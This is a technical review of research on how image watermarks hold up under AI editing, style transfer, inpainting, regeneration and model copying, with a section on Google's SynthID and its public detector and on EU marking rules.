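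The thresholds are the least likely explanation for VINE's much lower score with Kontext in the SafeMark tests. Those tests allow one false positive in a hundred, while W-Bench allows one in a thousand, so VINE should have scored higher in the SafeMark tests. The likely causes are the editor, the instructions and the pictures. Stricter thresholds also hardly affected the strongest methods in Lee and Cho's benchmark. Gaussian Shading's average TPR, including the distorted copies, was still at least 99% at a nominal false-positive rate of one in a million.

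High watermark survival under "FLUX" in Lee and Cho's benchmark does not conflict with low survival under FLUX.1 Kontext, because the editors use the source picture differently. Kontext starts from fresh noise and uses an encoded copy of the source as a guide, so it can rebuild every pixel. Prompt-to-Prompt and FlowEdit stay closer to the source at moderate settings. Lee and Cho's main FLUX setting was also especially mild, raising an automatic score for how well the picture matched the new prompt by only 0.06, compared with 0.32 for FlowEdit with Stable Diffusion 3.

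Edit strength cannot fully explain the results, because Gaussian Shading also survived FlowEdit's strongest settings. Its message affects the whole composition, and its extractor combines thousands of weak signals. VINE and TrustMark add a faint pattern to the finished pixels, and nothing requires an editing model to reproduce that pattern. Tree-Ring's results show that placing a watermark in the starting noise is not enough by itself to make it survive. None of the three studies ran Gaussian Shading and VINE through Kontext with the same instructions, which would be the most useful additional test.

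### When the watermarked picture supplies the style

Lee and Cho's style edits change the style of the watermarked picture but keep its scene. An artist may worry about the reverse case, in which someone applies the style of a watermarked painting to an unrelated photograph. The result has the painting's colours and brushwork but none of its objects or layout.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested whether watermarks survive style transfer in *StyleMark*, using seven style-transfer models and 500 pairs of paintings and photographs. Five general-purpose watermarks failed, with bit accuracies between 0.47 and 0.51, about the level of chance. StyleMark, which hides a 30-bit message in the brushwork, reached 0.99 on AdaIN, the one style-transfer model used in its training, and between 0.82 and 0.90 on the other six.

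The design follows from how AdaIN works. A neural network converts the photograph and the painting into features, and AdaIN gives each channel of the photograph's features the mean and standard deviation of the painting's:

new feature = σₛ (c − μ_c) / σ_c + μₛ,

where c is a feature of the photograph, μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of its channel, and μₛ and σₛ are those of the painting. The painting's outlines do not appear in the formula, so a watermark in the outlines is lost. A watermark that shifts μₛ or σₛ passes into the new picture together with the style.

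StyleMark's embedder adds the message to the painting's style features and rebuilds the painting from them using the same formula. Another loss penalizes changes to the structural features, which pushes the message into the brushwork. During training, the extractor recovers the message from both the marked painting and photographs that AdaIN has restyled using that painting.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained two of the general watermarks, MBRS and FakeTagger, within StyleMark's training framework, but both still performed at chance. When they kept the framework and replaced only StyleMark's embedder and extractor with those of MBRS, the average bit accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.49. Training on style transfer was therefore not enough without an embedder that could put the message into the style features.

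Because the message is only 30 bits long, a bit accuracy of 0.82 may not be enough for reliable detection. If bit errors were independent, about 93% of pictures would be detected at a false-positive rate of 1%, which requires 22 correct bits. Only about 36% would be detected at a rate of 0.01%, which requires 26. The tests covered seven dedicated style-transfer networks, most of which extract style features in a similar way, but did not include a diffusion editor that imitates a painting.

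### How much of the watermark inpainting leaves

Inpainting replaces part of a picture, and the larger that part is, the less of the watermark can remain. If a watermark covers the picture evenly, and inpainting removes it from a share f of the pixels and leaves the rest untouched, the watermark's squared L2 norm falls to 1 − f of its original value, because it is a sum over pixels. The norm itself falls to √(1 − f) of its original value.

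An ideal extractor that used only the original pixels would lose score separation at that rate. One that averages over the whole picture would lose more, because its average signal falls to 1 − f while the replaced pixels still add as much noise as before.

When the editor replaces 30% of the picture, d' falls to 84% of its original value for the ideal extractor and to 70% for the averaging one. When it replaces 90%, d' falls to 32% and 10% respectively. If scores are normally distributed and the false-positive rate is 1%, a watermark with an initial d' of 10 would then have a TPR of about 80% with the ideal extractor but only 9% with the averaging one. An extractor that can find the surviving area therefore has a much greater advantage after a large edit than after a small one.

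The W-Bench results fit the prediction that moderate inpainting leaves enough signal to detect a strong watermark. Lu and colleagues tested UltraEdit with and without a mask. With masks that covered 10% to 60% of the picture, detection rose from 8% to 99.6% for MBRS, from 51% to 99% for StegaStamp, from 43% to 77% for TrustMark and from 87% to nearly 100% for VINE-Robust.

Whether a watermark survives inpainting also depends on what the tool does outside the mask. A diffusion inpainter may pass the whole picture through its encoder and decoder, which can damage a watermark even in areas that look unchanged. TrustMark detection was only 60% with a different inpainting model and masks of the same sizes. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask avoids this damage, but it weakens a watermark that the inpainting model adds, as with Stable Signature.

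### Watermarks that can be found in part of a picture

*Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents an extractor designed to locate the part of an image where the watermark survives. For each pixel, it estimates whether a watermark is present and what the 32 message bits are, then combines the bits only from pixels that appear to be marked. The researchers trained it on images pasted together from random pieces of marked and unmarked pictures, so it learned to tell the two apart.

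The table compares WAM with three older methods on 10,000 photographs. In the inpainting test, an erasing model called LaMa replaced objects covering about 30% of each picture on average. In the last column, only 10% of the picture carried the watermark. False-positive rates were at most 0.1%.

| Watermark | TPR, unedited | TPR, about 30% repainted | TPR, only 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 77% | 45% | 1% |
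| SSL | 99.9% | 68% | 0.4% |
| FNNS | 99.6% | 89% | 39% |
| WAM | 100% | 98% | 100% |

WAM's advantage was greatest when little of the watermark remained, as the calculation predicts. It read about 31 of the 32 bits when a tenth of a 256 by 256 pixel picture was marked. When Sander and colleagues hid five different messages in separate tenths of a picture, WAM could tell them apart. It could therefore identify each source in a picture assembled from several watermarked ones.

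WAM lets the user choose how much of a picture must be marked for the whole picture to count as watermarked. In these tests, the threshold was 7% of the pixels. The choice matters because an artist who uses an AI tool to remove one lamp post may not want a platform to label her photograph as AI-generated.

Even an extractor that can locate a watermark needs the marked pixels to survive. Yao and colleagues tested five object watermarks: WAM and MaskWM, which are designed for localized watermarking, and three whole-picture methods that they confined to the object. Generative edits could destroy the message by regenerating the object, but also by repainting only its surroundings. MaskWM recovered messages best overall but also changed the pictures most. Messages were harder to recover from small objects than from large ones.

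## Experiments that vary the embedding parameters

Before marking an image, an owner chooses an embedding strength, a message length and a pattern. Tests on untouched images can fail to show how much these choices matter. For rib removal, Zhang and colleagues varied the training weight on recovering the logo relative to leaving the image unchanged. Raising this weight from 0.1 to 10 lowered the marked images' PSNR from 49.8 to 43.2 decibels, so the typical pixel change rose from about 0.8 to 1.8 grey levels. The extractor recovered the logo from every test image at all five weights, and did the same for logos from 32 to 256 pixels across.

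These tests covered one task and one logo, and they used images straight from the embedder, so they do not show what happens in a surrogate's outputs. The size test also varied less than it seems to, because the group padded small logos with white to fill a square of 256 by 256 pixels. A 32-pixel logo covers only 1/64 of that square, so an all-white picture would have a correlation of at least 0.99 with it, above the 0.95 that counts as success. The success rate alone therefore cannot show that the extractor returned the logo, but it probably did, because the reported correlation was 0.9999.

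Other results in the same paper suggest that embedding choices matter more for surrogates than for directly marked images. The group compared two watermarks for rib removal, a grey "IEEE" logo and a colour picture of a flower. They embedded each with a network trained for that picture alone and with a network that could embed any of ten pictures. The extractor recovered the watermark from every directly marked image, whichever network had embedded it. The table shows the success rates for surrogates.

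| Surrogate and loss | IEEE, own network | IEEE, shared network | Flower, own network | Flower, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, squared | 93% | 89% | 73% | 94% |
| 9 residual blocks, squared | 100% | 90% | 83% | 97% |
| 16 residual blocks, squared | 100% | 94% | 89% | 97% |
| U-Net, squared | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, perceptual + adversarial | 71% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

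Changing the hidden picture moved the success rate by up to 29 percentage points, and which picture worked better depended on the surrogate. The shared network changed pixels by about 2 grey levels instead of about 1. With the squared-loss surrogates, its extraction was better for the flower but slightly worse for the IEEE logo. The larger pixel changes cannot fully explain these differences, since the shared network also had to handle ten pictures.

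The squared-loss argument gives a reason to expect the extraction weight to affect the watermark in copied models too, because leaving out a watermark of 1.8 grey levels raises a surrogate's loss more than four times as much as leaving out one of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues did not train surrogates at the different weights, so this prediction is untested.

### How a ceiling hides sensitivity

A watermark can lose much of its score separation, d', before its detection rate falls noticeably. If marked and unmarked scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the TPR at a 1% false-positive rate is Φ(d' − 2.33), the same relation as in the theorem on regeneration. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the 2.33 becomes 4.75.

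| Score separation d' | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at one-in-a-million FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 89% |
| 3 | 75% | 4% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.3% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, a fall in d' from 8 to 6 lowers the detection rate by about 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 8,400. A fall from 3 to 2 is half as large but lowers it by 38 points. A researcher with 100 test images would almost certainly miss the first drop but would easily notice the second. At the stricter threshold, the fall from 8 to 6 lowers the detection rate by about 11 points, so a parameter that seems harmless in a paper may matter to a platform that needs very few false alarms.

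### Strength and layout in the starting noise

Lee and Cho avoided the ceiling by measuring d' itself. They varied the embedding strength in Tree-Ring and in their own ring-pattern method, HSTR. For each Fourier coefficient F that they altered and its pattern value W, the new coefficient was

(1 − α)F + αW,

where α is the strength. At α = 1, the pattern replaces the random coefficient completely, as it does in ordinary Tree-Ring. Lee and Cho tried five strengths from 0.15 to 1, then edited the pictures with InfEdit, FlowEdit on Stable Diffusion 3 and one version of Prompt-to-Prompt, which gave about 15,000 edited pictures.

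Post-edit d' rose at every step in all six pairings of method and editor, and it still did when any one of the seven later distortions, such as JPEG compression, was added. Across the 30 combinations of method, editor and strength, d' before editing accounted for 96% of the variation in d' after editing. Including the watermarking method in the prediction explained almost no further variation, and including the editor explained about two percentage points more. However, both methods use similar ring patterns, so a pixel watermark might not follow the same relationship.

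Because TPR cannot exceed 100%, this gain may add few detections in unedited pictures but many in edited ones. Suppose an edit leaves 60% of d', about as much as most methods kept after the first edit in Lee and Cho's chain. A watermark with a d' of 4 drops to 2.4, and its TPR falls from 95% to 53% under the bell-curve assumption. A watermark that starts at 8 drops to 4.8 and is still detected in more than 99% of pictures. An owner who tested only unedited pictures would see a 5-point difference between the two watermarks and miss the 46-point difference after the edit.

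Stronger watermarks made the pictures differ more from those the model would have generated without a watermark. Between the lowest and highest strengths, the PSNR against those unmarked pictures fell from 18.2 to 12.5 decibels for HSTR and from 19.3 to 13.0 for Tree-Ring. The typical pixel difference roughly doubled in both cases, to about 60 grey levels. A difference that large would ruin an existing photograph, but in a newly generated picture it may only mean a different composition, so these figures measure the change in the picture more than any loss of quality.

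Lee and Cho also tested whether the arrangement of the pattern matters when d' before editing is held constant. They made two versions of HSTR, each altering 307 coefficients in one channel of the noise. One version placed them at neighbouring angles around the rings, and the other spread them out. They adjusted the strength so that both versions had the same d' before editing, first about 5 and then about 8.

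Raising the watermark's initial strength from a d' of 5 to 8 increased d' after editing by 1.3 to 2.1. Changing the layout altered it by at most 0.15, and all six 95% confidence intervals included zero. But some intervals extended to about 1 in one direction, so the experiment does not rule out a layout effect half as large as the effect of strength. Near the detection threshold, a difference of 1 in d' can change the detection result in more than a third of cases.

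### Strength and context in autoregressive models

For watermarks that favour green tokens, the embedding strength is the number the generator adds to the model's score for each green token before picking a token. Adding 1 multiplies the odds of a green token by 2.7, adding 2 by 7.4, and adding 4 by 55.

A second parameter is the context size, the number of preceding tokens that, together with the secret key, determine which tokens are green at each position. The baseline version of WMAR, by Jovanović and colleagues, uses a context of one. With a context of three, the extractor can reliably identify the same green tokens only if all three preceding tokens come back unchanged when it converts the picture to tokens. If each token independently has a 50% chance of surviving an edit, a token and its context all survive 25% of the time with a context of one, but only 6% of the time with a context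 of three.

The group changed one parameter at a time in a model that generates 256×256-pixel images, and tested 1,000 images for each setting. The baseline had a strength of 2, a context of one token and a quarter of the codebook marked green. The table gives the TPR at a false-positive rate of 1%. The column for simple changes averages the results for blur, noise, JPEG compression and brightening, and the autoencoder column averages the results for six compression networks.

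| Setting | Untouched | Simple changes | Autoencoders | Regeneration | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 92% | 79% | 70% | 16.3 |
| Strength 1 | 100% | 69% | 40% | 29% | 16.2 |
| Strength 4 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 18.8 |
| Context of two tokens | 100% | 82% | 57% | 41% | 15.7 |
| Context of three tokens | 100% | 73% | 39% | 24% | 15.9 |
| Context of three neighbouring tokens | 100% | 69% | 36% | 22% | 16.1 |
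| Half the codebook green | 100% | 86% | 63% | 51% | 15.7 |

None of the parameters seems to affect detection on untouched pictures, but after regeneration the TPR ranges from 22% to 86% depending on the settings. Only a strength of 4 clearly harmed the pictures, compared with an FID of 16.7 for the model without a watermark. Using tokens that are close together in the picture as context, instead of the last three generated, did not help.

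With a smaller context, the same division into green and red also recurs more often, which can make the rule easier to work out and the watermark easier to forge. Jovanović and colleagues think this is less of a danger for images than for text, as long as outsiders cannot access the tokeniser, but they did not test this.

A test that is too hard can hide a parameter's effect, just as one that is too easy can. After rotations, mirror flips and crops, the TPR was 1% for every setting in the table, the same as chance. Embedding more green tokens could not help, because these transformations alter nearly every token. When the group added a second signal for undoing the transformations, the average TPR rose from 1% to 82%.

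### The usable range of strengths

A stronger watermark is not always easier to read. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) tests a pixel watermark that divides a 256 by 256 picture into square blocks and writes one bit in each. An embedder network computes a change in brightness, which the owner can multiply by any factor without retraining. The extractor was trained only on undistorted pictures marked with a factor of 1. The table gives the share of bits it misread in 1,000 marked but otherwise unaltered pictures.

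| Message | Block width | Factor 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 32 pixels | 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 1.5% |
| 256 bits | 16 pixels | 13% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| 1,024 bits | 8 pixels | 12% | 1.7% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 16,384 bits | 2 pixels | 32% | 13% | 0.06% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 14% |

Errors rise on both sides of the trained value, and they rise faster for longer messages. If an owner accepts at most one wrong bit in a thousand, three of the six factors work for the 64-bit message, two for the middle lengths and one for the longest.

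Bistroń and Piotrowski attribute the upper limit to clipping, which occurs when a marked pixel would be brighter than white or darker than black. Clipping is unlikely to be the main cause, because the watermark typically changes pixels by only 3 to 4 grey levels at a factor of 1. Even doubling that change would clip only pixels that are already almost black or white. The extractor was also trained at only one watermark strength, which could explain errors at higher strengths on pixels of any brightness. Training it at several strengths would distinguish between the two explanations.

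The narrow range matters much less for detecting a message than for reading a long one exactly. At a factor of 2, the extractor still reads about 85.5% of the 16,384 bits correctly, or about 14,000. An unmarked picture would match about 8,200 by chance. If the chance matches are independent, their standard deviation is 64, which puts the marked picture some 90 standard deviations above chance. An owner could therefore still easily tell that the picture is hers, even if a full licence text stored in it could no longer be recovered.

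For the 64-bit message, raising the strength factor from 1 to 1.5 did improve bit accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 75, from 71% to 75%. If all bits are equally reliable and fail independently, this would raise the true-positive rate from about 87% to 98% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The typical pixel change also grew, from about 2.8 to 4.2 grey levels.

Message length also had little effect until the picture was damaged. At a factor of 1, the extractor misread 0.01% of the bits for both 64-bit and 1,024-bit messages. After mild JPEG compression (quality 90), it misread 11% of the bits in the short message and 37% in the long one. After a crop to 80% of the picture's area, it misread 18% and 46%. Bistroń and Piotrowski excluded regeneration and generative editing, so these results do not show whether larger blocks would help against them.

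### Extractor training, thresholds and transformation strength

Three other settings can change the detection rate as much as an embedding parameter does. A comparison that varies one of them along with the strength cannot isolate the effect of either.

Extractor training had the clearest effect in the copying experiments, where fine-tuning the extractor alone took many surrogates from 0% to 100%. Jovanović and colleagues kept the strength, context and green share of WMAR fixed and retrained the image decoder and the encoder that the extractor uses. This raised the TPR after regeneration from 43% to 70% on the model in the table above. On RAR-XL, another autoregressive model with the same watermark settings, the TPR rose from 29% to 79%, so RAR-XL kept its watermark less well than the first model before retraining and better afterwards. The new decoder also alters the pictures slightly, so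 the gain does not come from the extractor alone.

Bistroń and Piotrowski fine-tuned only the extractor and left the embedder unchanged. Training on blur, colour changes and inverted bright areas cut the error from 1.6% to 0.01% on mildly blurred pictures, and from 40% to 7.5% on pictures with scattered black and white pixels, a distortion that the training had not included. But adding compression to the training increased the error on compressed pictures. With video compression, the error rose from 11% to 20% at a compression level that the training had covered. With JPEG, it rose from 29% to 40% at quality 75.

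They conclude that the compressed pictures no longer contain the information and that better extractor training cannot restore it. This overstates the evidence, because the original extractor read 89% of the bits from the same video-compressed pictures. At least that much information remained, and the fine-tuned extractor failed to use it. Their result is a reason for caution about this training procedure, which they tried on one extractor design.

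The detection threshold changes the TPR without changing the watermark or the scores. When Lee and Cho recalculated their thresholds from 600 unmarked pictures instead of 100, average TPRs after editing and distortion changed by up to 4 points. When they raised the thresholds until no unmarked picture passed, Tree-Ring's average TPR with InfEdit fell from 47% to 32%, while that of HSQR, their QR-code method, stayed close to 100%. If one study uses a stronger watermark and a stricter threshold than another, the effects on TPR can cancel out. d' does not depend on the threshold, so it is the better measure for a parameter sweep.

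Transformation strength is easy to confuse with watermark strength, especially when a paper calls both "strength". The effect of transformation strength depends on the editor, and the same setting on two editors does not mean the same amount of editing. Across the four settings of one Prompt-to-Prompt editor, Tree-Ring's average TPR, including distorted copies, stayed between 38% and 40%. Across the four settings of FlowEdit with Stable Diffusion 3, it fell from 58% to 17%.

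Measuring the damage to the picture helps, but transformations that do similar damage can affect the watermark very differently. In Bistroń and Piotrowski's tests, halving the brightness and cropping to half the area both left a PSNR of about 12 decibels. The extractor misread 0.01% of the bits in a 64-bit message after the brightness change and 49% after the crop. A stronger watermark would help little against the crop, which moves the blocks away from where the extractor looks for them.

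### A sweep for a particular task

The owner of a rain-removal or super-resolution service can't determine from these experiments which strength to choose. Szyller and colleagues used a single trigger rate for all their tasks, and Lee and Cho report their strength results as averages over all five kinds of edit.

A verifier would need a grid with parameter values along one side and tasks along the other. For transformations, each cell would contain d' and the TPR after the edit, plus the quality of the marked picture. The unmarked scores should come from unmarked pictures put through the same edit. Five strengths, four tasks and 500 pictures per cell make 10,000 edited marked pictures, fewer than Lee and Cho produced for their strength test. The range should include strengths low enough for the watermark to fail, so that at least some cells in each row fall below the ceiling.

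Testing copying requires more training because every setting needs its own surrogates. With five strengths, four tasks and two surrogate designs, the researcher would train 40 surrogates on marked outputs and 8 on unmarked outputs for comparison. The copier's cropping and other training choices should stay the same along each row. The researcher should score every copy twice, once with the original extractor and once with an extractor fine-tuned on a different surrogate.

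Such a grid would also show which remedy to try when detection fails. If d' rises with strength in copies of a rain-removal model, the owner can trade some image quality for better detection. If d' stays near zero at every strength in copies of a super-resolution model, strengthening the pattern is unlikely to help, and the owner would do better to try one that moves with the picture when a copier crops it.

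## What deployed watermarking systems show

A company that watermarks every image its models produce needs one design that works for portraits, logos and retouched photographs, and it has to keep detecting old watermarks for years. The main example is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023 and which OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao now also use. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain how the image version works and why Google built it that way.

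### One embedder for every model

SynthID adds its watermark to the finished pixels, so a single embedder can serve all of Google's current and future image models. A mark in the starting noise or the decoder would depend on one generator's design. Reading a pixel mark also takes less compute than running a diffusion model backwards, which Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading require. Gowal and colleagues expect to run the extractor several orders of magnitude more often than the embedder, because platforms may eventually check most of the images people share. They aim for the embedder to add less than 10% to image generation time.

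Write x for an image, f for the embedder, g for the extractor and T for a random change such as a crop. Training minimises the average of

ℓ(g(T(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(T(x)), unmarked),

where ℓ penalises wrong answers, while a limit on the visible difference between x and f(x) keeps the mark hidden. The second term covers unmarked images that have gone through the same changes, so the extractor learns not to mistake signs of editing for a watermark.

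SynthID computes a detection score separately from the message, which can identify the model or customer an image came from. To turn the score into a decision, Gowal and colleagues avoid the assumption that bits from unmarked images are fair coin flips. They compare the image with n unmarked calibration images and compute

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1),

where k is the number of calibration images that score at least as high. If 4 out of 9,999 do, p is 0.0005, and the image passes a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This rate holds only if the unmarked images people upload resemble the calibration images. A similar comparison with marked images allows the system to give no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

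Google can retrain the extractor at any time, but it cannot change the watermark in an image that is already online. Retraining may therefore improve detection of old images, but any weakness in the watermarks from an old embedder lasts as long as those images circulate.

### The attacks Google planned for

Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove a watermark, forge one, alter its message, or steal the watermarking models and their secret keys. The danger depends on what the attacker has. Someone with the extractor's weights can easily find image changes that defeat it, and someone with marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures can study how they differ. Google keeps its models private and mainly aims to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale.

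The embedder ties the pattern to the picture's content to prevent people from copying a watermark from one picture to another. The group also tested the system against weak regeneration models, such as autoencoders, and describes it as robust to them, but gives no scores. Robustness to weak models would not establish robustness to stronger regeneration. In *WAVES*, Tree-Ring survived a latent-diffusion autoencoder far better than it survived a diffusion pass.

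### The published robustness test

The public figures are for SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partners, not for the system that marks Google's own images. SynthID-O hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. Gowal and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs with 30 transformations that anyone could apply with a phone or ordinary software. These include rotations, flips, brightness changes, photo filters, and added text or logos.

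The tests applied each transformation at random strengths and at its harshest setting, within limits that kept the content recognisable. Each method had a single detection threshold, set so that an average of 0.1% of unmarked images were wrongly detected as watermarked after the harshest transformations. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at the harshest settings for SynthID-O and two of the comparison methods.

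| Transformations | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Text and logo overlays | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Spatial | 99.97% | 76% | 15–16% |
| Combinations | 98.1% | 56% | 27–28% |
| All | 99.7% | 83% | 67% |

SynthID-O's advantage comes mostly from its performance on images altered by spatial changes or by several changes combined. A more visible mark does not explain this advantage, since human raters, who gave 10,000 ratings of generated pictures for each method, found the fewest added flaws with SynthID-O and the most with StegaStamp. Its separate detection score also helped. Counting correct message bits instead lowered SynthID-O's TPR after the harshest combinations from 98% to about 92%.

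The comparison somewhat favours SynthID-O because its developers also chose the transformations. More importantly, these results cannot be used to predict how it would perform under regeneration or AI editing, because a method can be weak against one kind of change and strong against another. StegaStamp, for example, did worst here after spatial changes, but in *WAVES* it survived most diffusion passes at the same false-positive rate.

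Gowal and colleagues give no scores for restyling or inpainting. SynthID is a pixel watermark, like VINE and TrustMark. In laboratory tests, FLUX.1 Kontext removed those two from most pictures when given drastic instructions. SynthID may do better, but its results on crops and filters are not evidence that it does. The reported scores are also averages for whole groups of transformations, so there is no separate figure for enlargement.

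### The public detector

The SynthID Detector is a website that checks images, video and audio for the watermark. Google first gave access to selected testers (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). It announced a wider release on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site is open to users worldwide. Rijo (2026) dates the opening to 6 October in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

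Google DeepMind's product page, *Google SynthID*, lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as partners whose output the detector can recognise, with Apple to follow. OpenAI's images are clearly included, since the company began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API in May 2026 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). OpenAI also attaches signed metadata, which can carry more detail but is easily lost in a screenshot. Kohli (2025) described Nvidia as adopting SynthID for videos from its Cosmos model, so Nvidia's place on the list does not establish that the detector covers still images from its models.

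Other checkers detect fewer companies' watermarks. The Gemini app detects only Google's, and OpenAI's checker detects only OpenAI's. The SynthID Detector can therefore find an intact watermark in a ChatGPT image when the Gemini app does not.

A negative result has several other possible causes. OpenAI warns that compression, cropping, noise and edits can degrade the watermark, and that some images predate it or come from unsupported products. Google is less careful in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini users. It tells them that a missing watermark means Google AI did not create or edit the image, but it also warns that many alterations can make a watermark undetectable, so it is safer to treat a missing watermark as inconclusive.

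Opening the detector also helps attackers, who can now check whether the watermark is still detectable in an altered image. For images, however, the site reports only whether it detected a watermark. An and colleagues' attackers learned much more because their extractor returned a whole logo. Google also limits daily use and, as Rijo reports, forbids bulk checking by software.

### Partly edited images

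The detector shows which segments of video and audio carry the watermark, but not which part of an image does. Google says a positive result in Gemini means that its AI created or edited "all or part" of the image, so a lightly retouched photograph can get the same result as a fully generated image. WAM's extractor, by contrast, maps the watermarked pixels.

Small edits may also escape detection. Google lists "likely too small an edit" as one reason for an unclear result in Gemini, and very simple or abstract content as another. It advises users to crop screenshots tightly and not to upload collages. This advice suggests that unmarked surroundings weaken the signal, as they do for an extractor that averages over a whole picture, though Google does not give that explanation. Gowal and colleagues list handling partly marked content as future work.

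### The EU's robustness requirement

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, according to the law firm PLMJ. ComplianceHub.wiki points out that the article does not specify how robust a watermark must be. The article alone therefore does not settle whether a mark that survives cropping but not AI restyling is good enough.

The amending law, which Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duty to 2 December 2026 only for older systems. Systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

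A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives providers a way to show that they comply. According to the law firm PLMJ, the kinds of marking the code describes include an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to remove. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that providers do not have to mark content already in circulation before 2 August. Many unmarked AI images will therefore stay online, however robust newer watermarks are.

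### Scale, cost and error rates

A company can apply a pixel watermark to billions of images. Gowal and colleagues put the total at over ten billion images and video frames in October 2025. A year later, Google's figure was 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google evidently finds the overhead of marking and checking them acceptable, though the figure of less than 10% extra generation time is a target rather than a measurement.

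Watermarking at this scale also involves images that benchmarks of ordinary photographs rarely include, such as flat logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and black-and-white pictures. A watermark is harder to hide in some of these, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. Public uploads could also reveal which edits people make, including screenshots of screenshots and combinations that researchers hadn't thought to test.

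The number of detections does not give an error rate, because when an upload comes back negative, Google usually cannot tell whether the image lost its watermark or never had one. False positives are just as hard to count. Rijo reports that Google handles about a million verification requests a day across its services and acknowledges that false positives occur very rarely, but that the detector's documentation gives no accuracy rates.

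Suppose all million requests were for images and the false-positive rate was 0.1%, as in the SynthID-O test. If 1% of the images were marked, there would be about 10,000 correct detections and 990 false ones, so one positive result in eleven would be wrong. If half were marked, only about one in a thousand would be wrong. The reliability of a positive result therefore depends heavily on what share of the uploaded images are marked.

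Google could estimate missed detections by searching a database of images it had generated for uploads that tested negative. Gowal and colleagues explored using such searches alongside watermarking. But the searches produce more false matches as the database grows, and they could miss the most heavily edited images too.

None of the accuracy figures here comes from an outside test of a production detector. Such a test would apply the same crops, restyling and enlargement to marked and unmarked images of known origin. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculated that showing a false-positive rate below one in a thousand would take 3,688 unmarked images. The Gemini app allows about ten image checks a day, so one account would need just over a year to check that many. OpenAI has offered API access to its checker since July 2026, which makes a large test of its watermarks more practical.

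### Copies of a watermarked service

Deployed systems provide even less evidence about whether watermarks survive when a model is copied. Someone who steals an image model's weights can leave out SynthID's embedder, which is separate from the model. A surrogate trained on a service's marked outputs might learn the watermark along with the task, but Gowal and colleagues did not test this.

The squared-loss argument gives no clear prediction for SynthID. SynthID's pattern depends on the picture, and a surrogate can learn the pattern if it is predictable from the input. But Gowal and colleagues also recommend some randomness, which a surrogate would average out. They suggest patterns that are hard for a surrogate to learn in order to protect the watermarking system, but such patterns could also prevent a copied image model from inheriting the mark.

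If the detector found SynthID in a suspect model's outputs, the model's operator might be passing requests to Google's or OpenAI's service, or might have run finished pictures through a Google editing tool. To test whether models learn the watermark from training images, a researcher would have to train some surrogate models on marked outputs and others on unmarked outputs of the same service, then generate new pictures without using any tool that adds SynthID. A higher detection rate for the surrogates trained on marked outputs would be evidence that they had learned the watermark.
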